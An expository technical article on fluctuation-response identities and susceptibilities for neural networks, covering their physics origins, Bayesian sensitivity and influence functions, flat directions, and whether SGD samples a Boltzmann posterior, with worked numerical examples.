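# Linear response and fluctuation-based susceptibilities for studying neural networks

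## How a sensitivity becomes a covariance

A susceptibility is the rate at which an average property of a system changes when something outside the system changes slightly. In the textbook example, a piece of aluminium in a weak magnetic field acquires a weak magnetisation proportional to the field, and the susceptibility is the constant of proportionality. Linear response theory is the branch of statistical physics that deals with these small, proportional changes. Its central result is that the susceptibility of a system in thermal equilibrium is proportional to a covariance between two quantities that fluctuate in the undisturbed system, so it can be found without applying the field. The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together around their averages.

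Researchers now apply this result to trained neural networks, where the outside influence is a change in the training data. For example, they can estimate how a network would differ if it had seen more computer code by measuring how quantities vary together near the existing network. This method is valid only under assumptions that are easy to overlook, partly because the literature uses the name "fluctuation-dissipation" for several different results.

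### Weights, loss and posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which together form a vector w. Each training example z pairs an input x with a correct output y. The loss on that example is ℓ(w; z) = −log p(y | x, w), where p(y | x, w) is the probability the network assigns to y given x. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. The population loss L(w) is the average of this loss over the distribution q from which examples are drawn. We can't compute it exactly because we don't have every possible example, so in practice we average over a finite set of n examples to get the empirical loss. The theory below uses the population loss, but reported estimates use the empirical loss.

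Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train. At each step it picks a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short distance downhill:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L_batch(w(t))

The learning rate η sets the step size. Because every batch is different, the weights keep fluctuating even after the loss stops falling.

An observable φ(w) is any number computed from the weights w, such as the loss on one example, the average loss on a benchmark, or a single weight. It can also be the loss as it varies with one component, meaning a chosen subset of the weights such as one layer.

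To speak of an observable's average, one needs a distribution over weights. The posterior is the distribution

p(w) = exp[−nβL(w)] π(w) / Z

where π(w) is the prior (a weighting of the possible weights before any data come in) and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor β is the inverse temperature. As β goes to zero the loss stops mattering and only the prior remains; as β grows, the posterior concentrates on weights with low loss. With β = 1 and the empirical loss in place of L, this is the ordinary posterior of Bayesian statistics, because exp(−n × average loss) is just the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the n correct answers.

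The posterior has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives a physical system in thermal equilibrium a probability proportional to exp(−βH) of being in a state with energy H. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) matches weights to physical states, loss to energy, and a shift in the data to an external field. A large network's full posterior is too broad to sample, so *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prior with a Gaussian centred on the weights of one trained network.

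The local posterior is proportional to exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²], where w* is the trained network and γ controls how strongly the quadratic term pulls samples back towards it. The derivation below works for any prior, so it also applies to the local posterior.

### From pollen grains to linear response

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water jiggle under the microscope, and later found that chips of glass and particles of smoke do the same. Einstein explained the motion in 1905, as Smoluchowski did independently, by the impacts of water molecules. The impacts that kick a resting grain about also slow down a grain that something is pulling through the water, so the size of the kicks and the strength of the drag cannot be independent. Einstein's relation makes this exact:

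μ = D / (k_B T)

In Einstein's relation, D = μk_BT, the diffusion coefficient D measures how fast an undisturbed grain wanders, the mobility μ is the drift speed per unit of force, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. One can therefore learn how a grain responds to a pull by watching a grain that nobody pulls. Marini Bettolo Marconi, Puglisi and colleagues (2008), in their review *Fluctuation-Dissipation*, count this as the first example of a fluctuation-dissipation relation. Together with Perrin's experiments, Einstein's theory also gave a value for Avogadro's number and convinced even Ostwald, who had rejected atoms, that they exist.

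The idea then spread from grains to other systems. In 1928 Nyquist explained the small random voltage across a resistor with no current and related its size to the resistance. Onsager proposed in 1931 that an external disturbance dies away, on average, by the same law as a chance fluctuation. Callen and Welton proved a general form of Nyquist's relation in 1951, and Green (1954) and Kubo (1957) gave formulas for the response of almost any quantity to almost any weak force. Physicists now routinely use these formulas. For example, they can find the viscosity of a model liquid by simulating it at rest and adding up the correlations in its internal stresses, without shearing it.

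### The static response identity

The simplest member of this family involves no time at all, and it is the one that work on networks relies on most. Suppose the training data come from a distribution q, and let q′ be some other distribution, the probe. Mix them in proportion h:

qₕ = (1 − h)q + hq′

At h = 0.1, one example in ten comes from the probe. A loss is an average over examples, so the loss on the mixture is the same mixture of losses. With L′ for the loss on the probe data,

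Lₕ(w) = (1 − h)L(w) + hL′(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

The average of an observable under the new posterior is a ratio of two integrals, ⟨φ⟩ₕ = N(h)/Z(h), with

N(h) = ∫ φ(w) exp[−nβLₕ(w)] π(w) dw

Z(h) = ∫ exp[−nβLₕ(w)] π(w) dw

Now differentiate with respect to h. The only place where h appears is inside the exponential, and differentiating the exponential brings down a factor −nβΔL(w). Setting h = 0 and dividing by Z turns both integrals back into averages over the original posterior:

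(1/Z) dN/dh = −nβ⟨φ ΔL⟩

(1/Z) dZ/dh = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩

The quotient rule combines them:

d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh = (1/Z) dN/dh − (N/Z)(1/Z) dZ/dh = −nβ(⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The bracket on the right is the definition of a covariance. Following the convention of Baker and colleagues, divide by nβ and call the result the susceptibility:

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov[φ, ΔL]

Dividing by nβ simplifies the right-hand side, but one must then multiply χ by nβ to recover the actual rate of change. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains the minus sign by picturing the posterior as a cloud of sampled networks. Adding probe data multiplies the importance of each sample by exp[−nβhΔL(w)], which shifts importance from samples that do relatively badly on the probe data to those that do relatively well. The average of φ therefore falls if φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, and stays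 the same if the two are unrelated.

Physics texts often write the perturbed energy as H − hF, which gives the same identity with a plus sign in front of the covariance. When the energy is both the observable and the perturbation, the identity becomes an old fact about heat, that the energy a body absorbs per degree of warming is proportional to the variance of its energy at fixed temperature.

The proof requires only that the posterior has an exponential form and that the integrals converge and permit differentiation. The loss need not be bowl-shaped and may have many minima, and it doesn't matter how the weights were obtained. For any smoothly varying family of distributions pₕ, the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ₕ equals the covariance of φ with d(log pₕ)/dh. The exponential form makes d(log pₕ)/dh equal to −nβΔL plus a constant, and we can compute ΔL by running the network on data. For a distribution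 of unknown shape, the covariance formula still holds, but d(log pₕ)/dh is unknown.

Because ΔL is a difference of averages over examples, χ can be split into contributions from single examples. Elliott and Murfet define the per-sample susceptibility of φ to an example z as −Cov[φ, ℓ(w; z) − L(w)]. The susceptibility to any probe distribution is the average of these values over that distribution, so the same samples of w can be used to estimate χ for any shift in the data.

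### One weight, worked through

Suppose the data are numbers with mean 0 and the model has a single weight w. The loss is half the mean squared distance from w to the data, so L(w) = w²/2 plus a constant. With a flat prior and nβ = 100 (for example, 100 examples at β = 1), the posterior is proportional to exp(−50w²). This is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/100, so a typical sample lies about 0.1 from zero.

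The probe data have a mean 2 higher. Their loss is (w − 2)²/2 plus a constant, and the squares cancel in the difference: ΔL = −2w plus a constant. Choose the weight itself as the observable. Then

Cov[w, ΔL] = −2 Var(w) = −2 × 0.01 = −0.02

and so χ = 0.02. The actual rate of change is nβχ = 100 × 0.02 = 2. At h = 0.1 the predicted shift in the average weight is 0.2.

A direct calculation confirms the covariance prediction. A mixture of nine parts data with mean 0 and one part data with mean 2 has mean 0.2. The loss on the mixture is (w − 0.2)²/2 plus a constant, and the posterior is a normal distribution centered at 0.2. The average weight has therefore moved from 0 to 0.2.

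The covariance calculation evaluated the probe loss on samples from the old posterior, without fitting the model to the mixture. This saves no work for a one-weight model, but for a network that takes weeks to train, it replaces a second training run with a sampling problem.

### A magnet with a wall in it

A covariance can also show how the parts of a system connect, as Elliott and Murfet demonstrate on the Ising model, the standard toy model of a magnet. The model is a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, and each pair of neighbours that agree lowers the energy. The spins point at random at low β (high temperature), but nearly all of them align at high β. On a very large grid this change is sharp and occurs at a critical β of about 0.4407.

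Elliott and Murfet built a wall in a 20 by 20 grid of spins by deleting a column down the middle, except for one site left as a gap. They picked one spin in the left half as a probe. At each of a range of temperatures, they drew 20,000 samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes to the grid and accepts or rejects them so that states occur with their Boltzmann probabilities. They then computed the covariance of the probe spin with the total spin of each half. By the static response identity, β times each covariance is the change in that half's average total spin per unit of field, for a small field applied to the probe spin alone.

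For β between about 0.3 and 0.4, the fluctuations alone clearly place the probe on the left. Its covariance with the left half grows quickly while its covariance with the right half stays small, and near β = 0.35 the ratio between them exceeds 25. But adding up the left and right totals requires knowing where the wall is, so the experiment assigns a spin to one of two given regions and does not discover the regions.

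Outside that window the method fails because the covariances, though correct, carry little information about the wall. Below about β = 0.2 the spins are nearly independent, so both covariances are small. Near the critical point correlations extend across the whole grid, so both covariances become large and their ratio falls towards 1. Elliott and Murfet attribute this to correlations that pass through the gap. Presumably some of the correlation also travels around the grid, which wraps so that its outermost columns are neighbours along their full height.

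Above the critical point, both estimated covariances collapse, but these estimates are wrong. The true covariances are large because, at equilibrium, the grid spends half its time mostly up and half mostly down. The sampler gets stuck in whichever state it first falls into and never reaches the other, so the estimates reflect only the variation within that state. Elliott and Murfet draw a parallel with neural networks, where researchers deliberately sample only the part of the posterior around one trained solution.

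In a second experiment, Elliott and Murfet masked the edges of the grid to remove the wraparound and put a horizontal wall across the right half only. This left an open region A on the left, with region B above the wall and region C below it. With two probes in each region and 20,000 samples at β = 0.44, they filled a table of covariances with one row per probe and one column per region, an example of a response matrix. Every probe had its largest entry, between about 25 and 41, in its own region's column. Probes in B had entries of at most about 1 for C, and vice versa. In A, the upper probe had entries of about 15 for B and 3 for C, while the lower probe had about 4 for B and 13 for C. The table therefore shows some of the layout within a region as well as the barrier between regions, even though the temperature was close to the one at which the first grid gave nothing useful. How well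 a susceptibility separates parts depends on the system as much as on the temperature.

### Three results under one name

Elliott and Murfet call the identity χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL] the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Wang and colleagues use the more careful name "static fluctuation–response relation" and call the other name loose. "Fluctuation-dissipation theorem" also refers to a theorem about time and a set of relations about SGD, and evidence for one of these results need not be evidence for another.

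The static response identity compares the distributions before and after the perturbation. It holds if both have the Boltzmann form with the same β. It doesn't describe dynamics or dissipation, so it gives the new average but not how long the system takes to reach it.

The dynamic fluctuation-dissipation theorem describes the journey. Give an equilibrium system a brief push through some quantity A (so that the energy becomes H − F(t)A for a force F), and follow another quantity B for a time t afterwards. In the form Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues derive from Kubo's argument, the response is

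R(t) = −β d/dt ⟨A(0)B(t)⟩

where the average on the right runs over the undisturbed motion. The response to a push thus follows from how quickly B forgets an earlier value of A. If the memory dies out completely, adding up the response over all later times gives β(⟨AB⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨B⟩), which is the static answer again. The theorem needs more than the static identity does, however. The system must start in equilibrium and its motion must preserve that equilibrium. For noisy motion, the derivation also uses symmetry under time reversal: a film of the fluctuations must look statistically the same when run backwards. That symmetry goes with detailed balance, the condition that every transition happens as often as its reverse, so that no net flow circulates.

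Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues show that a response formula holds for any system, in or out of equilibrium, that loses its dependence on its starting point and settles into a smooth stationary distribution ρ. As in the derivation above, the formula involves the slope of log ρ, but outside equilibrium ρ is usually unknown.

Yaida (2018), *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derives the stationarity relations. If the distribution over weights that SGD produces has stopped changing, the average of any observable is the same before and after one more training step. Applying this to simple observables gives equations relating the learning rate, the gradient noise and the weights. The derivation assumes only stationarity, not a Boltzmann distribution, detailed balance or Gaussian noise. The relations involve no perturbation, so they contain no susceptibility.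 A training run could satisfy all of them while its weights followed a distribution very different from exp[−nβL(w)].

Researchers who estimate χ for a neural network choose the posterior and then sample from it. For that distribution, the static identity follows from calculus, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can still test whether the samples follow the chosen distribution, and whether a network that SGD trains on altered data changes as the posterior average does.

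### What "linear" excludes

A derivative at h = 0 describes small changes. The physicist Nico van Kampen objected to linear response theory on the grounds that these changes might have to be uselessly small, because in a chaotic system two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially fast. He estimated that the linear formula for the electrons in a conductor would hold for one second only if the electric field were below 10⁻²⁰ volts per metre, yet Ohm's law works at ordinary voltages.

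Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues reply that van Kampen considered single trajectories, whereas the theory concerns averages over many trajectories, which behave far more regularly. Simulations of an ion in liquid argon support this reply. Under a force of about 10⁵ electronvolts per centimetre, the directly measured response agreed rather well with the one computed from fluctuations in the undisturbed system. Similarly, a neural network's susceptibility predicts how an average over the posterior changes, and a particular retrained network may change differently.

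Averages can also depend nonlinearly on h, as the one-weight example shows. If the observable is w² and everything else stays the same, its average in the undisturbed posterior is 0.01. The covariance of w² with −2w is zero by symmetry, so the predicted response is zero. But after the shift the average is 0.01 + 4h², which is 0.05 at h = 0.1. The identity is still correct because the slope at h = 0 is zero. The change is entirely second order in h, and a susceptibility includes only the first-order term.

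As a rough test, h is small enough if nβh times the standard deviation of ΔL is well below 1, because that product measures how unevenly the perturbation reweights the samples. In the example it equals 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, which fails the test. The prediction for the average weight was still exact, but only because a quadratic loss makes that response linear in h. The test also gets stricter with more data. In the example, quadrupling nβ halves the safe range of h. Elliott and Murfet give a similar warning about using susceptibilities to choose training data. The calculation gives a direction in which to change the data, but it is valid only for small steps, and the step size has to be tuned.

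In some systems, there are points where the response is not proportional to the disturbance, however small the disturbance is. In an infinitely large Ising magnet, the susceptibility diverges as the temperature approaches the critical value, and at that value the magnetisation is no longer proportional to the field. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, found something similar in linear regression trained by SGD, where the susceptibility diverges as the number of weights approaches the number of training examples from below. Beyond this point, they found that the susceptibility is undefined because the effect of a disturbance never dies away.

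## The same identity in Bayesian statistics, from 1996

Statisticians reached the static response identity by studying how much their conclusions depended on their assumptions. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, and sensible people may choose different ones. Repeating the analysis under every plausible prior takes a lot of computation. Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, instead considered small changes to the prior and showed that the rate at which a posterior average changes in response is a posterior covariance.

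Suppose the prior π changes to π + εu, for a function u and small ε, and is then rescaled to sum to one. The posterior average of φ changes at the rate Cov[φ, u/π]. If the prior changes to π exp(εu) instead, the rate is Cov[φ, u]. Both covariances are over the original posterior, so one set of samples from it is enough to estimate them. Ruggeri and Wasserman, among others, used an equivalent of the first formula in 1993, before Gustafson's general treatment of the identity.

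### From the prior to a single example

Elliott and Murfet credit Gustafson with "local case sensitivity", the rate at which a posterior average changes with the weight of one training example. But Gustafson changed the prior, not the data. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, takes the term from later work by Millar and Stewart. The same calculation works for changes to the prior or to an example's weight, because the posterior is a product of the prior and one factor per example.

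Give each training example an importance ρᵢ, normally equal to 1, and write ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i. The reweighted posterior is

p_ρ(w) ∝ exp[−β Σᵢ ρᵢℓᵢ(w)] π(w)

Setting ρᵢ = 0 deletes the example and setting ρᵢ = 2 duplicates it. Differentiating as before, with ρᵢ in place of h, brings down a factor −βℓᵢ(w) from the exponential, so at ρ = 1

∂⟨φ⟩/∂ρᵢ = −β Cov[φ, ℓᵢ]

This is also Gustafson's second formula with u = −βℓᵢ. The factor n from the earlier identity disappears because one example contributes only 1/n of the average loss.

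The derivative describes a slight change in an example's importance, but people usually want to know what happens if the example is missing altogether. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (2025) calls the first analysis local and the second global. We can compare them in the one-weight model from the previous section. With β = 1 and 100 numbers whose mean is 0, the posterior of w has variance 1/100. If one of the numbers is 3, the covariance of w with its loss ℓᵢ = (w − 3)²/2 is −0.03, so deleting it, which lowers ρᵢ by 1, should change the average weight by about −0.03. The exact average weight after the deletion is the mean of the remaining 99 numbers, −3/99, or about −0.0303.

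Iba also gives the second derivative, which is a covariance-like average of three quantities:

∂²⟨φ⟩/∂ρᵢ∂ρⱼ = β² ⟨(φ − ⟨φ⟩)(ℓᵢ − ⟨ℓᵢ⟩)(ℓⱼ − ⟨ℓⱼ⟩)⟩

In the example, this adds −0.0003 and makes the prediction correct to four decimal places. It also accounts for interactions, such as when deleting either of two near-duplicates has little effect but deleting both has a large one.

### What statisticians used it for

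Millar and Stewart (2007), in *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*, looked for the data points that most affect a fitted model as a whole. They measured how far the posterior moves using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This divergence is zero at ρᵢ = 1, and its curvature there is the posterior variance of example i's log-likelihood, −ℓᵢ. An example is therefore influential if the model's fit to it varies across plausible parameter settings. The same variance is the example's effect on its own loss, because the covariance becomes a variance when φ = ℓᵢ.

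Elliott and Murfet also find the identity in work by Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018) on variational Bayes, which uses it in the opposite direction, to obtain fluctuations from responses. Variational Bayes avoids sampling by choosing, from a family of simple distributions, the one that best matches the posterior. The most common family treats all parameters as independent, so the fit contains no covariances and tends to understate the variances, but its averages are often much more accurate. Adding a small term tθ₁ to the log posterior, where θ₁ is the first parameter, shifts the averages. By the identity, the shift per unit of t equals the covariances with θ₁. The shift in the fitted averages is easy to compute, so it can replace the covariances that the approximation gets wrong.

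For example, suppose a normal posterior has two parameters, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The independent fit gives each parameter a variance of 0.36 and the pair a covariance of 0, but its means are exact. Adding tθ₁ to the log posterior therefore moves the fitted means of θ₁ and θ₂ by t and 0.8t. The slopes with respect to t, 1 and 0.8, are the correct variance of θ₁ and its covariance with θ₂.

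Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, asked how much a posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. Their example is a model of the 2016 US presidential election, where the pollsters could easily have reached different people. The posterior variance measures something else, which is how uncertain one should be if the model is right. To estimate variation under new data, the usual bootstrap draws many artificial datasets from the real one and recomputes the posterior for each. Giordano and Broderick instead use a single set of posterior samples to compute a score for each example, ψᵢ = −n Cov[φ, ℓᵢ] at β = 1. The variance of the scores across examples, divided by n, estimates the variance of the posterior average.

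In the one-weight model, the score of each number is the number itself. If the 100 numbers have variance 4, the method gives 4/100 = 0.04, which is the squared standard error of their mean. The posterior variance is 0.01 whatever the variance of the data, because the loss assumes a variance of 1. The covariance method therefore gives the right sampling variance even though the model is wrong about the noise. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) extends the method to clustered data, where groups of observations are independent of one another but observations within a group are not.

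Giordano and Broderick prove that their variance estimate converges to the correct value when the number of parameters is fixed and the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. They also argue that it generally fails to converge when the number of parameters grows with the data, though it can remain a useful approximation. The identity for ∂⟨φ⟩/∂ρᵢ holds without either condition.

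Iba studies the full matrix of covariances Wᵢⱼ = Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ], with a row and a column for every example. This is a response matrix whose observables are losses on examples. Earlier statisticians had used its main eigenvectors to summarise which groups of examples affect a model together. Iba shows that these eigenvectors also capture most of the variation under new data. Dropping the smaller eigenvectors changes the covariance of φ with any ℓᵢ by at most the posterior standard deviation of φ times the square root of the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. For 100 numbers with variance 1, the one-weight model's matrix has one eigenvalue of 1, another of 0.005 and 98 zeros, so a single eigenvector describes nearly all of the model's sensitivity to the data.

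### The classical influence function

An older method answers the question about single examples without a posterior. It treats training as a search for the single best w and estimates how that w moves when one example gains importance. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, trace the method to Cook's 1977 work on linear regression and a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg. Koh and Liang applied it to machine-learning models in 2017.

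Let w*(ρ) be the minimum of the reweighted loss (1/n) Σₖ ρₖℓₖ(w). The gradient is zero there. When ρᵢ rises slightly, the gradient of example i counts for more, and the minimum must move until the total is zero again:

(1/n)∇ℓᵢ + H ∂w*/∂ρᵢ = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If H has an inverse, solving for the movement of w* and applying the chain rule gives the classical influence function:

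∂φ(w*)/∂ρᵢ = −(1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The covariance leads to the same formula when the loss has one well-curved minimum. Near w*, the loss is approximately L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). For large nβ the prior hardly matters, and the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred at w* with covariance matrix (nβH)⁻¹. That distribution is so narrow that φ and ℓᵢ are nearly linear across it. The covariance of two linear functions is the slope of one, times the covariance matrix, times the slope of the other:

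Cov[φ, ℓᵢ] ≈ (1/nβ) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Multiplying by −β cancels β and gives exactly the classical formula. Elliott and Murfet show that the error in the approximate covariance is of order 1/(nβ)², so in this setting the posterior temperature affects only the corrections to this formula.

Kreer and colleagues calculate one correction, from the curvatures of φ and ℓᵢ, treating the posterior as exactly normal. Elliott and Murfet's expansion also includes the skewness of the loss around its minimum, which contributes terms of the same order. These terms matter most when φ has zero slope at w*, because the classical formula then predicts no effect. With a one-weight loss λw²/2 + αw³/6 plus a fourth-power term, the covariance of w² with w is about −2α/(λ³(nβ)²), which is proportional to the skewness α. In the earlier example, where w² showed no first-order response, α was zero.

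The average loss also has zero slope at its minimum. Observables built from it, including the one used for the local learning coefficient (a measure of model complexity), therefore respond in ways the classical formula does not capture.

### Flat directions

Rotating the coordinates to line up with the eigenvectors of H makes the leading term easier to read. If λⱼ is the curvature in direction j and ∂ⱼ is the slope in that direction, then

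Cov[φ, ℓᵢ] ≈ (1/nβ) Σⱼ (1/λⱼ) ∂ⱼφ ∂ⱼℓᵢ

The posterior spreads furthest in the directions where the loss rises most slowly, and Elliott and Murfet conclude that these flattest directions dominate the covariance. If the slopes are the same, a direction with curvature 0.04 contributes a hundred times as much to the covariance as one with curvature 4.

However, the slopes are often far from equal. A standard property of the logarithmic loss is that, if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, the square of ∂ⱼℓ at the true weights, averaged over examples, equals λⱼ. The loss on a typical example therefore has a slope of about √λⱼ, which is small in flat directions. If φ is the loss on another example from the same distribution, the product of two such slopes cancels the factor 1/λⱼ, and flat and steep directions count about equally. This agrees with Iba's analysis, in which the nonzero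 eigenvalues of W that survive are all close to 1 for large samples from a well-curved, correct model. Flat directions dominate when φ or the new data vary along them much more than the training examples do.

When some λⱼ is zero, 1/λⱼ is undefined and the classical formula fails. Kreer and colleagues note that neural networks generally have Hessians with zero eigenvalues. One reason, in networks built from rectified linear units, is that these units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number therefore leaves the network's output the same, so the loss is constant along a curve through weight space, regardless of the kind or amount of data.

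A common fix, called damping, adds a small constant γ to every curvature before inverting. Computing the covariance requires no inverse, but the posterior's integrals must be finite. If the prior is flat and the loss is constant along an infinite line, the posterior cannot be normalized, so its covariances are undefined too. Either the prior or a penalty, as in the local posterior, must limit the posterior's spread.

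### How much the covariance gains

Kreer and colleagues show that a normal approximation to the local posterior recovers damping. Its leading term contains (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so a direction of zero curvature receives the weight 1/γ. If the loss is exactly quadratic and φ is linear, the covariance equals the damped formula, so sampling has no advantage over using the formula directly.

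The gain comes from directions in which the loss has zero curvature at w* but rises further out, because the Hessian at w* does not capture that rise and the covariance does. For a single weight with loss w⁴ and nβ = 100, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so damping alone sets the Hessian-based variance, which is 10 when γ = 0.1 and 1 when γ = 1. The true variances under the local posterior are about 0.034 and 0.033, and they hardly depend on γ because the loss itself confines the samples. As nβ grows, the true variance shrinks as 1/√(nβ), more slowly than the 1/(nβ) of a minimum with positive curvature.

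Directions that never rise are different. Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and in every training example x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the targets average 0. Under half the squared error, the loss is (a + b)²/2 plus a constant, so it determines a + b and leaves a − b free. Let nβ = 100, and centre the penalty on a = b = 0. Now mix in probe data with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 1. The covariance gives these rates of change per unit of h, the proportion of probe data:

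| Penalty γ | Rate for a | Rate for a + b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Raising γ from 1 to 10 cuts the response of a almost tenfold and barely changes the response of a + b. Both responses are well defined and a sampler could estimate them accurately, but the response of a mainly reflects the researcher's choice of penalty.

The response is large at small γ because, without a penalty, the best fit to the mixture is a = 1, b = −1 for any h above zero, however small. The minimum therefore jumps and has no finite rate of change. Gradient descent would move towards that point only slowly, since the gradient along the flat direction is proportional to h. How far a network moves then depends on how long it trains, which neither the loss nor γ represents.

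For the penalty to matter this much, φ and the probe loss must both vary along the flat direction. Elliott and Murfet rule this out for losses on individual examples when all the weight settings that minimise L make the same predictions. This condition holds if the model can reproduce the true distribution, but it covers only inputs that occur in the training distribution. The probe in the example above introduces an input that never occurred there. The choice of γ therefore needs the most checking for shifts towards unfamiliar data.

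More data does not necessarily remove the dependence on the prior either. Gustafson calculated the largest rate of change that a small alteration of the prior could cause in a well-curved model with k parameters. As n grows, this rate scales as n to the power −(1 − k/p)/2, where p determines which alterations count as small. At p = 1, a small alteration can mix in any other prior, while at p = ∞ it can change the prior density only by a limited factor at each point. At p = 2, which worked best in Gustafson's one-parameter examples, the worst-case rate falls with more data for one parameter, stays level for two and rises for three or more. This rate is an upper bound, and a particular Gaussian penalty may have a much smaller effect. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous rule for choosing β and γ, and that both are part of the definition of the local posterior. Two estimates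 of the same example's influence made with different values of γ can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

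## Does SGD settle into an equilibrium? The work of 2017 to 2019

The covariance formulas so far average over a posterior that the researcher specifies. But the networks people use are trained with SGD, and the formulas don't guarantee that SGD visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If it did, one could keep training after the loss levels off, record the weights, and compute susceptibilities from them. Between 2017 and 2019, several researchers worked out how close SGD comes to sampling from the posterior. Their answers look contradictory unless one separates three claims about late training.

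### Stationarity, detailed balance and the Boltzmann distribution

If we train a thousand copies of a network, each on its own random sequence of batches, stationarity means that the fraction of copies in any region of weight space stops changing, even though each copy keeps moving.

Detailed balance is a stronger condition than stationarity. It requires that as many copies cross between any two regions in one direction as in the other, which keeps the number in each region constant. A stationary distribution can violate detailed balance, because copies could move steadily around a ring of regions, from A to B to C and back to A, without changing the number in each.

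The strongest claim is that SGD's distribution is the Boltzmann distribution of the loss, with density proportional to exp[−L(w)/T] for a single temperature T, which plays the role of 1/(nβ). A process can have this distribution and still circulate along the contours of L. The algebra below shows that SGD near a minimum cannot do both, so for SGD the Boltzmann claim also implies detailed balance.

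The static response identity requires the strongest of these claims, so evidence that training has become stationary is not enough to justify estimating susceptibilities from SGD's own fluctuations.

### SGD as a cheap sampler

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposed using SGD with a constant learning rate to sample from a posterior. Such a run first heads for a minimum and then bounces around it. They asked which settings make the cloud of bounces resemble the posterior, and made four assumptions:

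- The gradient noise (the difference between a batch's gradient and the full gradient) is Gaussian with covariance C/b, where b is the batch size.
- C is the same everywhere that SGD goes.
- The steps are small enough for a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion under a pull and random kicks, to replace them.
- The loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.

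Under these assumptions the weights move like a grain on a spring in a liquid, which mathematicians call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred at the minimum, and its covariance matrix Σ solves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/b) C

where H is the Hessian. The left side is the rate at which the pull of the loss narrows the cloud, and the right side is the rate at which the noise widens it.

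A Boltzmann distribution at temperature T has covariance Σ = TH⁻¹. Substituting this makes the left side 2T times the identity matrix, so C must equal (2bT/η)I. The Boltzmann claim therefore holds only if the gradient noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions. If the noise is isotropic with variance c per direction, then T = ηc/(2b), so doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the temperature.

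Mandt and colleagues did not expect isotropic noise, so they looked for the best compromise. The learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior is

η* = 2bd / (n Tr C)

where d is the number of weights and Tr C is the total noise variance. They also showed that replacing the learning rate with the matrix (2b/n)C⁻¹ makes the match exact under their assumptions, because it compensates for the unevenness of the noise. This matrix has d² entries, far too many for a large network, and keeping only its diagonal makes the match approximate again.

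In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the equation for Σ closely predicted the covariance of the SGD iterates. This is a favourable test because linear regression has an exactly quadratic loss.

### Equal fluctuations, unequal responses

A model with two weights shows what uneven noise does. Let the loss be L = x²/2 + 5y², so the curvature is 1 along x and 10 along y, and let the gradient noise have variance 1 along x and 10 along y. Noise proportional to curvature is a natural case because, as described in the previous section, the average squared slope of the logarithmic loss at the true weights equals the curvature. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derive the same proportionality for linear regression with many more examples than weights.

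In a direction with curvature λ, the equation for Σ becomes 2λ × variance = (η/b)λ. The curvature cancels, leaving a variance of η/(2b) in both directions. The loss pulls y back ten times as hard as it pulls x back, but the random kicks along y also have ten times the variance. With b = 1 and η = 0.01, both variances are 0.005.

Now apply a small constant force h along x by adding −hx to the loss. The minimum moves by h, and SGD's average position moves with it. The same force along y moves the average by only h/10. In a Boltzmann distribution, the variance in each direction equals T times the response to a unit force, which gives two different temperatures here:

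| Direction | Curvature | Variance under SGD | Response to a unit force | Implied temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| y | 10 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Suppose a researcher treats the SGD iterates as posterior samples and sets nβ = 200, which gives the right response along x. The covariance formula then predicts a response along y that is ten times too large. Setting nβ = 20 corrects the prediction for y but makes the prediction for x ten times too small. Researchers later measured such ratios of fluctuation to response in trained networks.

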